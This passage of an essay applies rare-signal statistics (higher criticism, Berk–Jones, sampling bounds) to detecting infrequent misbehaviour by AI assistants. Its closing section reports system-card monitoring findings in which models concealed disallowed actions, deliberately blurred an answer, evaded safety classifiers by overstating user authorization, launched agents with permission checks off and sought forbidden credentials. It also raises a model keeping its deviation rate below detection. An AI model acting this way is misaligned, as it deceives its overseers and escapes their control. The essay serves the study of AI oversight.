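The supremum in this formula finds the most informative cut-off, as in the Gaussian case. If s is below 1, the number of deviating scores beyond the cut-off must exceed the chance variation in the number of sound scores there. If s is above 1, practically no sound scores lie beyond the cut-off, so detection only requires some deviating scores there.

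Heavier tails make detection harder. Suppose sound scores follow a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal one. By Cai and Wu's formula, detecting 100 deviations in a million then requires a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations instead of 2.15. The likelihood ratio keeps rising with more extreme scores in the normal case, but in the Laplace case it stops rising once a score reaches the size of the shift, so scores beyond that point are no stronger evidence of deviation.

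Deviating scores can also be detectable when they are no higher on average than sound scores. If they are normally distributed with mean 0 but vary more than sound scores, then according to the theory, 100 of them in a million are detectable once their standard deviation exceeds about 1.7. Scores could vary more in this way if a deviation made some transcripts look unusually suspicious and others unusually innocent.

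If only deviating transcripts can receive a certain score, observing that score once is enough to show that some transcripts deviate, as with the unapproved bank transfer mentioned earlier.

Cai and Wu find that when the shift varies among deviating transcripts, only the largest possible shift affects the boundary. But this result can be misleading at realistic sample sizes. Suppose 10 of the 100 deviating transcripts have a large shift and the other 90 have almost none. As n grows without limit, a factor of ten becomes negligible compared with any positive power of n, so the boundary is the same as if all 100 had the large shift. In a million transcripts the difference matters, because 10 deviations require a shift of 3.1 and 100 require only 2.15.

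### More than one score per transcript

A transcript can have several scores, for example from different judges or for different kinds of misconduct. Cai and Wu's method requires a single number that can be ranked. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, points out that combining several measurements into one may lose information, so the limit for the combined score may differ from the limit for the original data.

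Kotekal removes this restriction with the theory of large deviations, which describes how quickly the probabilities of unusual events shrink. He uses the probability that a sound record has a likelihood ratio of about n^t, rather than ranking the records. If that probability is n^(−I(t)), the boundary has the same form as Cai and Wu's, with t in place of γ(s) and I(t) in place of s. The method works for several scores at once and for entire random curves.

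Suppose two judges score each transcript, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 on transcripts without a deviation. A deviation raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, perhaps because the answer is polite but wrong. By Kotekal's formula for normally distributed scores, a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations in each score is enough to detect 100 such transcripts in a million, because the judges rarely disagree this way on other transcripts. If the evaluator averages the two scores, the shifts cancel and she can't detect the deviation, however large they are.

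To use the best test, however, an evaluator has to know which direction deviations move the scores. If she is looking for an unknown kind of misbehavior, she usually doesn't. The formula gives the limit for someone who does, so she may not be able to reach it.

### How far to trust the theory at real sample sizes

These boundaries describe what happens as n grows without limit, and a million transcripts are not enough to get close to that limit. With 100 deviations and a shift of 2.15, a standard bound based on the variance of the likelihood ratio shows that no test with a false alarm rate of 5%, even one designed for exactly that share and shift, has power above about 33%.

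A shift of 3 is roughly enough for detection. If the evaluator raises an alarm when 15 or more scores exceed 4.3, the false alarm rate is 2.8% and the power at this shift is 81%. At a shift of 2.15, the power is only 9%. The value of 2.15 is therefore best understood as a limit below which a search is hopeless, and a search starts to work only at some larger shift.

Donoho and Jin noticed the problem in their original paper. They considered deviations with b = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which are detectable in theory. At the best cut-off, the expected excess of high scores is only 1.64 standard deviations for a million scores and 2.29 for ten billion. The theoretical threshold for higher criticism is 2.29 for a million and 2.50 for ten billion, so the expected excess is below the threshold in both cases. They acknowledged that this raises the question of whether the theory holds in practice for small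 samples, and left that question for another occasion.

The predictions are more accurate further from the boundary. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), simulations with a million scores gave clearly different results when about 1,000 scores were shifted by 2 than when none were.

The theory also assumes that the scores are independent, but Jin and Ke show that the boundary stays the same for suitably scaled normal scores if each depends directly on only a few others. The test then has to account for those dependencies, which requires knowing them or estimating them well.

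A more serious difficulty is that the evaluator has to know F very accurately in its extreme tail. Suppose sound scores actually have a standard deviation of 1.05 rather than 1. Then about 21 of them, rather than 8.5, will exceed 4.3. A hundred deviating transcripts with a shift of 3 would add fewer than these 12 or 13 extra scores, and the test described above would raise a false alarm more than 90% of the time.

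Genetics has the same problem. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin compared the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukemia. They first rescaled the genes' scores, because the theoretical distribution for unaffected genes often doesn't match real data. When they assumed that unaffected genes' rescaled scores followed a normal distribution, they got a p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead estimated the chance distribution by randomly shuffling the data 1,000 times, the p-value was about 0.01. Both results suggest a real difference, but the first makes the evidence look much stronger.

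An evaluator of an AI assistant could measure F on transcripts that she knows to be sound, but she would need roughly 12 million of them to estimate the share of sound scores above 4.3 with a relative standard error of 10%. That precision requires about 100 scores above 4.3.

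## Higher criticism and how to use it on AI behavior

The statistician John Tukey introduced higher criticism to his students at Princeton in 1976 with a story that Donoho and Jin retell. A young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone would make 12.5 of them significant on average, slightly more than the psychologist found.

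Tukey turned this remark into a test of the whole collection of results. The number of tests significant by chance has a standard deviation of about 3.4, so 11 is 0.43 standard deviations below expectation. He suggested treating a count at least 2 standard deviations above expectation as evidence that the collection contains at least one real effect. The psychologist would have needed 20 significant tests to reach that threshold.

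### Building the statistic

Tukey's score uses a 5% cut-off, which may be the wrong one. If the real effects are few but fairly strong, they will show up more clearly among p-values below 0.1%. Donoho and Jin therefore calculate the score at every cut-off and take the highest.

Suppose an evaluator has n p-values, one for each transcript or each category of use. She sorts them from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, and uses each in turn as the cut-off. At the ith one, a share i/n of her p-values lies at or below the cut-off. If only chance is at work, the expected share is p₍ᵢ₎ itself, because a p-value then falls below any given cut-off with a probability equal to that cut-off. She divides the difference by the standard error of the share, and the largest result is the higher criticism statistic:

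$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{1\le i\le n/2}\ \frac{\sqrt n\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}$$

The search usually covers only the smaller half of the p-values, since rare deviations would not show up among the larger ones.

### Ten thousand categories of use

Suppose the evaluator divides an assistant's traffic into 10,000 categories by task, language and tool. In her sample, she expects an average of one failure per category by chance. But in 50 of the categories, a fault in the assistant raises the average to four. She doesn't know which categories these are, or whether there are any.

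The fault raises the average total number of failures from 10,000 to 10,150. The total has a standard deviation of about 100, so the increase is only 1.5 standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a test of the total would detect the fault only about 20% of the time.

Counting the categories with many failures works much better:

| Failures in a category | Categories expected by chance | Average with the fault | Excess in standard errors |
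|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2,642 | 2,675 | 0.7 |
| 3 or more | 803 | 837 | 1.3 |
| 4 or more | 190 | 217 | 2.0 |
| 5 or more | 36.6 | 55.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 or more | 5.9 | 16.7 | 4.4 |

About 17 categories have six or more failures, but chance alone would produce 6 such categories. No single category is convincing, because one with six failures could easily have occurred by chance.

A Bonferroni test uses only the worst category and corrects for its being picked from 10,000. To keep the false alarm rate below 5%, it requires a p-value below 0.000005, which takes nine failures in one category. A sound assistant produces such a category in 1.1% of tests and the faulty one in 66%. Higher criticism is a useful but modest improvement. With the search ending at six failures and an alarm threshold of 3.24, it detects the fault a little more than 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

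The evaluator can also use the test to choose where to look next. Of the 17 categories at the best cut-off, about 11 have the fault and 6 are there by chance. Collecting a second sample of the same size from each of these 17 categories takes a tiny fraction of the original work. If the fault is real, the second sample will contain about 49 failures, compared with the 17 expected without the fault.

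### What Donoho and Jin proved

The best test is a likelihood ratio test designed for the exact share of p-values that come from deviations and the exact strength of those deviations. The evaluator rarely knows either value, and a test designed for the wrong values can fail. Higher criticism needs neither, and Donoho and Jin proved that it becomes fully reliable everywhere above the detection boundary as n grows.

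The proof works because trying every cut-off raises the highest score that chance produces only to about √(2 log log n), which hardly grows with n. Above the boundary, the expected excess at the best cut-off grows like a power of n, so it eventually exceeds the highest chance score. The evaluator doesn't have to know which cut-off is best, because the maximum includes it. The result doesn't cover deviations exactly on the boundary.

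The advantage of higher criticism over Bonferroni depends on how the scores are distributed. For 100 deviating transcripts in a million with normally distributed scores, the advantage was small: the minimum detectable shift was 2.15 standard deviations for higher criticism and 2.22 for Bonferroni. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, Donoho and Jin's formulas give 3.3 and 6.5. Bonferroni does much worse in this case because it relies on the single highest score, and extreme scores are more common among sound transcripts.

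Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, adds up their logarithms. It works well when there are many faint effects, but Donoho and Jin show that it fails when effects are sparse, because noise from the other p-values swamps them.

### The Berk–Jones statistic

Higher criticism measures the excess in standard errors, which is a poor measure when the expected count is far below one. The Berk–Jones statistic compares the same two shares with a likelihood ratio instead:

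$$\mathrm{BJ} = \max_i\ n\left[\frac in\log\frac{i/n}{p_{(i)}} + \left(1-\frac in\right)\log\frac{1-i/n}{1-p_{(i)}}\right]$$

The maximum runs over cut-offs where the observed share exceeds the expected one. The difference becomes clear if the search in the category example continues beyond six failures:

| Failures in a category | Expected by chance | Average with the fault | Higher criticism score | Berk–Jones score |
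|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 5.9 | 16.7 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 7 or more | 0.83 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 8 or more | 0.10 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 9 or more | 0.011 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 3.9 |

The Berk–Jones score peaks at seven failures and then falls as the evidence shrinks to a single category, while the higher criticism score keeps rising. A sound assistant produces one category with nine failures in 1.1% of tests. That result gives a higher criticism score of 9.3 but a Berk–Jones score of only 3.5.

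Donoho and Jin show that both statistics reach the same detection boundary. They argue that for very large samples, higher criticism is still more powerful in part of the detectable range because its score grows faster with n. In their 2015 review, they also mention Walther's average likelihood ratio, which adds up the evidence over all cut-offs and compares favorably with both statistics at realistic sample sizes.

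### The smallest p-values

Higher criticism's best-known weakness is its instability at the smallest p-values. Under chance alone, the smallest of n p-values is usually somewhere near 1/n. But in 1% of data sets it is below 1/(100n), and the score at that cut-off is then about 10. To avoid these false alarms, the evaluator has to set a very high threshold, which reduces the test's power.

Donoho and Jin's remedy is to ignore cut-offs below 1/n. They simulated the thresholds for both versions, with between 1,000 and 125,000 p-values, and found that the number of p-values made little difference:

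| False alarm rate | Threshold with all p-values | Threshold without those below 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 4.7 | about 3.2 |
| 1% | about 10 | about 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 30 to 32 | about 5.0 |

This is why the search in the category example ended at six failures. The probability of seven or more failures by chance is 0.00008, just below 1 in 10,000.

The restriction makes the test less sensitive to very rare, strong faults. If only three categories had the fault, with an average of eight failures each, the restricted test would find it less than 10% of the time, while the Bonferroni test would find it 79% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect can run both tests. With the thresholds used above, the combined false alarm rate is about 2%.

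A related problem is that the large-sample formula for the threshold converges slowly. For 1,000 p-values at a 5% false alarm rate, the formula gives 3.0, while simulation gives 4.8 for the unrestricted version. With a threshold of 3.0, the smallest p-value alone would cause false alarms in about 9% of tests. The evaluator can easily find the right threshold by drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1, calculating the statistic, and repeating this many thousands of times.

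### Counts and categories of unequal size

Failure counts are whole numbers, so their p-values can take only a few values. This matters little when all the categories are about the same size. Chan (2023) proves in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* that higher criticism still reaches the detection boundary for Poisson counts with equal means. When the sizes vary, higher criticism no longer reaches the boundary, because small categories add noise but can't provide much evidence.

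Suppose the evaluator adds 90,000 rarely used categories, each with an expected 0.01 failures, to her original 10,000. At the cut-off that corresponded to six failures, the expected number of p-values given by the formula rises from 6 to 59. But a rarely used category reaches that cut-off only with two or more failures, so chance produces about 10 in total. The fault adds another 11, and because the resulting 21 is still well below 59, the evaluator sees no sign of the fault at this cut-off.

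For his proofs, Chan randomizes the p-values of discrete counts so that they spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this example, that makes 59 the correct expectation, but the excess of 11 is then only 1.4 standard errors. To deal with unequal category sizes, he calculates the statistic only for categories above a minimum size, tries several minimums and takes the highest result. Leaving out the rarely used categories restores the original 4.4 standard errors. Trying every possible minimum takes a lot of computing, so Chan suggests a few representative values. The evaluator has to repeat the same search in her simulations to get the right threshold.

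### Dependence and wrong baselines

Failures in different categories can have a common cause. If an outage affects a tool shared by 20 categories and causes six failures in each, the higher criticism score rises by about 8, although the assistant's own behavior hasn't changed. Donoho and Jin report that the test can work badly if used directly on strongly correlated data. If the evaluator knows the correlations, she can transform the data first, and the correlations may even help her. Otherwise, she can set her threshold by calculating the statistic on many separate periods of normal traffic, since these include the usual outages and other shared causes.

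A wrong baseline is harder to deal with. Suppose the assistant is sound, but half of the 10,000 categories average 0.5 failures and the other half 1.5, because some tasks are harder for the judge to label. The total still averages 10,000, so it doesn't reveal the problem. But about 337 categories will have four or more failures instead of the expected 190, an excess of nearly 11 standard errors, so the test will almost always raise a false alarm. The evaluator therefore needs a separate baseline for each category.

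Disease surveillance has the same problem, and Donoho and Jin describe how Neill and Lingwall handled it by comparing the number of cases in each region with past counts from the same region. If d of T past counts were higher than the current one, the p-value is (d + 1)/(T + 1). This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires a long history. To get a p-value as small as that of six failures in the example, the evaluator would need about 1,700 past periods. With daily counts, that is more than four years, and few AI systems stay the same for that long.

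### Versions that don't need a known baseline

Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, assume only that scores are symmetric about zero when only chance is at work, rather than that their distribution is known. An evaluator could meet this assumption by running the old and new versions of an assistant on the same prompts and subtracting the old suspicion score from the new one for each prompt. If the two versions behave identically, a positive difference of any size is as likely as a negative difference of the same size.

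She then sorts the differences by absolute size, starting with the largest, and keeps only their signs. At each position k, she subtracts the number of minus signs so far from the number of plus signs and divides by √k. The test statistic is the highest of these values. For example, if 70 of the 100 largest differences are positive, the value at k = 100 is (70 − 30)/√100 = 4. If the differences are symmetric around zero, their signs are like fair coin flips, so she can find the threshold by simulation.

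Arias-Castro and Wang prove that this test also reaches the detection boundary for normally distributed scores. For very rare deviations, an even simpler test did better in their simulations. It ranks the differences by absolute value, largest first, and counts how many are positive before the first negative one. The first five are all positive by chance once in 32 times. Both tests assume that deviations only raise the score. They also react to any other change that makes the differences asymmetric, such as a new writing style that the judge penalizes.

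The evaluator can compare failure counts by making a frequency table for each version. If both versions handled the same number of uses and fail equally often, each failure in a category is equally likely to come from either version, so the evaluator can compute a p-value for each category without knowing the baseline failure rate. Chan reports that Donoho and Kipnis applied higher criticism to such tables in 2022 and worked out which sparse differences it can detect when counts are low. They remarked that it was probably not the best test for low counts, and Chan shows that restricting it to categories with larger total counts makes it optimal.

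When counts are low, not knowing the baseline greatly weakens the evidence for a change. If all six failures in a category come from the new version, the p-value is 1 in 64, compared with about 1 in 1,700 when the evaluator knows that one failure is normal. More data from the old version helps a lot. With nine times as many uses of the old version as of the new one, six new failures against nine old ones give a p-value of about 1 in 440.

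### Uses on text from language models

Researchers have already applied these methods to language models, though to determine who wrote a text rather than to detect deviations in behavior. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2023) looks for a few human sentences in an article written mostly by a model. It measures how improbable each sentence is under a second language model, since human sentences tend to be less predictable. The p-value of a sentence is the share of model-written sentences of the same length that are at least as improbable. Higher criticism then combines the p-values, and the sentences with p-values below its best cut-off are listed as possible human edits.

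Their version divides by a standard error based on the observed share i/n instead of p₍ᵢ₎. This also deals with the instability described above, because the smallest p-value alone can then never produce a score above 1.

In one experiment, a human editor changed 18 biographies that ChatGPT had written, each 51 to 80 sentences long. Between 10% and 29% of the sentences in the final texts were edited. The score was higher for the edited version in all 18 cases. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the results depended on the second model:

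| Second model | Edited articles flagged | Unedited articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Three false alarms in 18 articles is more than the expected one, though chance could explain it. Bonferroni flagged no articles, but the comparison isn't quite fair to it. A Bonferroni test on 60 sentences needs a p-value below 0.1%. For most sentence lengths, Kashtan and Kipnis had only around a hundred reference sentences, so those p-values couldn't be much smaller than 1%. In a larger experiment with human sentences planted in model-written articles, higher criticism was more accurate than both the smallest p-value and a trained classifier in every setting.

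*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse problem, recognizing model-written text after people have edited it. The watermarks in the paper use a secret key to generate a random number for every possible next token, and the model is more likely to choose tokens with high numbers. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and get a p-value for each token. These p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in human text, while watermarked text has too many small ones. Each edit removes the signal from the changed token and from the next few, whose random numbers depended on it, so only some of the tokens in an edited text still carry the signal.

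Existing detectors add up a score over all the tokens. In an experiment with 1,000 texts of 400 tokens each and a false alarm rate of 1%, such a detector detected 87.8% of the unedited texts. After random synonyms replaced 5% of the tokens, it detected 64.7%. When the edits targeted the 5% of tokens with the strongest signal, it detected 30.2%.

Li and colleagues' test belongs to a family that includes higher criticism and Berk–Jones, and it leaves out the smallest p-values. It detected more of the edited texts than existing detectors did, and its advantage was larger against targeted edits. In theory, it also works on more predictable text, where the watermark is weak because the model is nearly certain of the next token. No test can work if the share of tokens that keep their signal falls below roughly 1/√n in a text of n tokens. For 400 tokens, that limit is 5%, or 20 tokens.

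### What a test for misaligned behavior would need

None of these studies applies higher criticism to misaligned behavior. Donoho and Jin's review lists uses in fields such as genetics, astronomy and disease surveillance, and the work on language models concerns authorship. The watermark results are weak evidence of how well the test would work on suspicion scores, because a watermark's secret key guarantees the distribution of the p-values in human text. An evaluator looking for misbehavior has no such guarantee and has to estimate the distribution from transcripts she believes are sound.

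With m of these reference transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so testing a million transcripts takes at least a million reference transcripts to reach the cut-offs that matter. With only a million, the reference count at each cut-off varies by chance as much as the sample count, which would shrink an excess of 4.4 standard errors to about 3.1. With ten million, the excess would be 4.2.

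The reference transcripts also have to resemble the tested ones in everything that affects the score. Kashtan and Kipnis had to compare sentences of equal length because longer sentences are more predictable on average, and they left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because the method didn't work on them. For suspicion scores, the evaluator would probably have to match length, language, topic and tool use, and score both sets with the same version of the judge. Matching on each additional feature splits the reference set into smaller groups, which raises the smallest possible p-value.

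The reference transcripts must be free of the deviation. If they come from an earlier version of the assistant that deliberately gave weak answers as often as the new version does, those answers will raise the reference scores by the same amount, and the test will find nothing unusual.

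## Why deviations rarer than one in ten thousand escape ordinary sampling

The tests described so far all need a sample that contains some deviations. Higher criticism can combine weak signs from many transcripts, but no analysis can reveal a deviation that never occurred during the test. For AI systems, ordinary sampling will usually miss deviations rarer than roughly one in 10,000, which can still occur many times once people use the system.

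### The argument

A typical evaluation set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues. Developers' own audits are somewhat larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes an audit in which another model probes the tested one in about 4,100 simulated sessions, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. If a particular deviation appeared in none of them, the rule of three would put its rate in sessions of this kind at no more than about 1 in 1,400. If the scenario alone determined the outcome, the bound would be about 1 in 700.

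Seeing at least one deviation with 95% probability takes about 3/p observations, where p is the deviation rate, or 30,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who needs six cases to find a pattern, as in the earlier example with 10,000 candidate features, needs about 105,000 observations for the same chance of getting them.

Judges also wrongly flag more than one in 10,000 transcripts, so most flags for such a rare deviation will be false. These false flags make the required sample much larger still, unless a reader can recognize the deviation in the flagged transcripts.

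Jones and colleagues write that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. The table compares two test sizes with a billion uses.

| Deviation rate | Chance that 1,000 observations show none | Chance that 10,000 observations show none | Average number in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 10,000 |
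| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 1,000 |

With 10,000 observations, an evaluator will almost certainly see a deviation that occurs once in 1,000 uses and will probably miss one that occurs once in 100,000. The chance of detection falls gradually between these rates, and one in 10,000 is a convenient round number in the middle.

By the rule of three, a system that shows no deviations in 10,000 observations could still have a deviation rate of 3 in 10,000, which would produce 300,000 deviations over a billion uses. A test of this size is likely to miss any deviation much rarer than 1 in 10,000, while a billion uses are likely to produce any deviation much more common than one in a billion. These two limits differ by a factor of 100,000. Making the test ten times larger reduces that factor to 10,000.

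A test can miss rare failures even if its queries are representative of deployment. Jones and colleagues distinguish two reasons a test can miss failures. The queries in deployment may differ from those in the test, or there may be far more of them. A developer can reduce the first problem by testing on real traffic, for example in a beta release, but the second remains.

### A limit that depends on the budget

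The main objection is that the threshold of one in 10,000 is arbitrary. Evaluators chose to use test sets of a few thousand inputs, and an evaluator with more money can look for rarer deviations. Suppose she has $10,000 and wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one deviation. The costs in the table are assumed, and they include running the model and judging the result.

| Kind of observation | Assumed cost | Observations | Rarest rate she can expect to see |
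|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | $0.001 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Long conversation | $0.10 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Brief agent task | $1 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Agent run of several hours | $30 | 333 | 1 in 110 |

On this budget, the limit is 1 in 10,000 only if each observation costs about 33 cents. The objection is therefore correct about the figure, which can be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred or more.

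Sampling millions of short answers is already practical. Angell and colleagues drew about three million outputs from each model they tested, but from only 313 requests. To catch a deviation that depends on an unusual input, an evaluator needs millions of different inputs that resemble real use, and these are much harder to get than millions of answers. Copies of real conversations are the obvious source, if users allow their use.

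Evaluations of long agent runs are far from able to detect deviations as rare as one in 10,000. The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluation had 122 runs across seven models, so even if none had shown a deviation, the upper bound on the average rate would have been 2.5%. Long runs are expensive, which limits the number of observations, and they are also the use that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 represents least well. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of scenarios with several agents.

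Long runs make deviations easier to see because each contains many actions. If each action independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a deviation, a run of 1,000 actions has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. An evaluator then has a 95% chance of seeing one within about 300 runs. But those runs cover only 300 different tasks, so she can easily miss a deviation that depends on the task.

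Testers can also use scenarios meant to make deviations more likely, instead of sampling ordinary use. The scenarios in Anthropic's audit include opportunities for misconduct and attempts at misuse. If such scenarios made a one-in-a-million deviation a thousand times more common, 4,100 sessions would have a 98% chance of showing it. But nobody knows how much more common the scenarios make a deviation, so testers can't use the result to estimate how often it will occur in ordinary use. Anthropic says that the absolute scores from its audit are often difficult to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models.

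A larger testing budget makes rarer deviations detectable, but every budget leaves some too rare to detect. Anthropic's staff discussed behaviors so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and the company calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations rather than a temporary blind spot. As long as deployment is many times larger than any test, some deviations too rare for the test to detect will occur in use.

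### Deployment logs

After release, the developer no longer has to generate the observations, and real traffic supplies the varied inputs that a test lacks. Suppose a deviation occurs once in a million uses, and a judge catches 90% of deviations and wrongly flags one clean transcript in 1,000. For a 95% chance of catching at least one deviation, the judge must screen about 3.3 million transcripts, and people must read the roughly 3,300 it flags. That is a lot of work, but a company can do it.

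OpenAI uses AI models to review millions of conversations for signs of misalignment. It found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This finding is useful, but it helps only modestly with rare deviations. If the same factor applied to them, reviewing only those conversations would halve the number of transcripts to review, from 3.3 million to about 1.7 million, but it would miss deviations that users don't notice.

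Logs record deviations only after they have happened. That may be too late for an irreversible action, but it hardly matters for a false claim about background work, which misleads a few thousand users and which the developer can then fix.

### The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield

In medicine, trials of the RotaShield vaccine missed a harm that later use revealed. The vaccine was for rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhea in infants. US regulators licensed it in August 1998, and its maker withdrew it in October 1999 because it could cause intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next.

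In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported five cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials and one among 4,633 infants in the comparison groups. But roughly 1 in 2,000 infants a year get the condition without the vaccine. Even if the vaccine had made no difference, there was a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases would fall in the vaccinated group. At the later estimate of one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, the vaccine would have caused about one of the cases in the trials, and nobody could have distinguished it from the others.

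By July 1999, a national system for suspected side effects had received reports of 15 cases in vaccinated infants. About 1.5 million doses had been given, and the CDC expected 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose by chance alone, so 15 reports were not clearly an excess. But people report only some cases, which suggested that the true number was larger. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. This timing was weaker evidence than it seems, because a doctor is more likely to suspect a vaccine given a few days earlier. The CDC recommended postponing further vaccinations while it investigated.

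*Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) started from sick infants instead of vaccinated ones, comparing 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not. The risk was much higher from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, and the researchers estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Later reviews put the figure at about 1 in 10,000. Finding 429 cases by following vaccinated infants would have meant following millions. An evaluator uses the same shortcut when she collects confirmed deviations from the logs and looks back at what their inputs have in common.

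*Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial of RotaTeq, a successor to RotaShield. The trial included 68,038 infants, more than four times as many as the RotaShield trials combined, and half received the vaccine. Within 42 days of any dose, there were six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group. The vaccine group had no cases within 42 days of the first dose, when RotaShield was most dangerous. With about 34,000 infants vaccinated, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 11,000 on the risk in that period, just low enough to exclude a risk like RotaShield's.

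The larger trial could detect rarer harms than smaller trials could, but it wasn't large enough to rule out a very low risk of intussusception. Monitoring after licensing showed that the current rotavirus vaccines also cause some cases. The CDC estimates the risk at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 vaccinated infants, and considers it far outweighed by the benefits.

### Failures less than once in a billion hours

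Software engineers discussed the same problem decades ago. Under aviation standards, the most critical systems should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) whether anyone could demonstrate such a low failure rate for a system that depends on complex software.

Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, its failure rate is constant, and the assessor starts with no preference for one rate over another. The probability that it will run for another t hours without a failure is then

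$$P(\text{no failure in } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing: models that extrapolate from how quickly engineers have been removing faults, calculations based on the system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. They found limits to what each can show, and concluded that combining them helps, but not enough to establish extremely low failure rates. A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but its makers can't show this beforehand.

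The formula works for uses as well as hours. After 10,000 clean transcripts, the probability of no deviation in the next billion uses is about 1 in 100,000. This forecast is too pessimistic for most systems because it assumes the uniform prior that Winkler and colleagues rejected for the contrast agent.

### Rates that Anthropic has published

Some AI developers now report deviation rates below one in 10,000, and these come from monitoring rather than ordinary tests. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. In one case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate.

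The card's second figure comes from Anthropic's automated monitoring, which found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, and no clear ones from the final version of the model. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option. To calculate an upper bound for the final version, a reader would need to know how many of its transcripts Anthropic screened and what share of cover-ups the monitoring misses.

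An ordinary test would have had little chance of finding deviations this rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs about 300,000 observations if the deviation occurs once in 100,000, and about 3 million if it occurs once in a million. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts for its whole alignment assessment. If 200,000 of them had been drawn from ordinary use, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million deviation would have been 18%. The real chance may have been higher because Anthropic aimed its tests at particular kinds of misbehavior.

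Anthropic first let the model into its internal agentic tools after a 24-hour test in which a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. It later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all from earlier versions, and writes that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed them. The main reason it gives is that its automated audits had difficulty imitating long sessions on computers with network access, where the incidents occurred. More audit sessions of the same kind might not have helped, so this is not a clear example of deviations passing a test because they were rare.

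A system that can control how rarely it deviates could keep the rate too low for a test to detect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that if a model avoided detection even after public release, the lack of concerning behavior would not be sufficient evidence of alignment, though it considers such evasion very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

The September 2026 system card reports similar monitoring of Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In fewer than 0.001%, it wrote scripts to start other agents with permission checks switched off. A completion is a much smaller unit than a session. For example, if a session had 200 completions and the deviations were spread evenly, a rate of 1 in 100,000 completions would mean 1 in 500 sessions. These rates may therefore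 not be comparable with those in the earlier card, which refers to "interactions" and "transcripts".

The mix of tasks matters even more. Anthropic screened training episodes for attempts to find or use credentials that the model should not have. In a fixed set of training environments, the screen flagged fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every earlier model and none for Mythos 5.1. Across the full set of environments used to train Mythos 5.1, it flagged 0.43%. The measured rate for the same model was therefore either zero or 43 times the 0.01% ceiling, depending on which tasks were counted.

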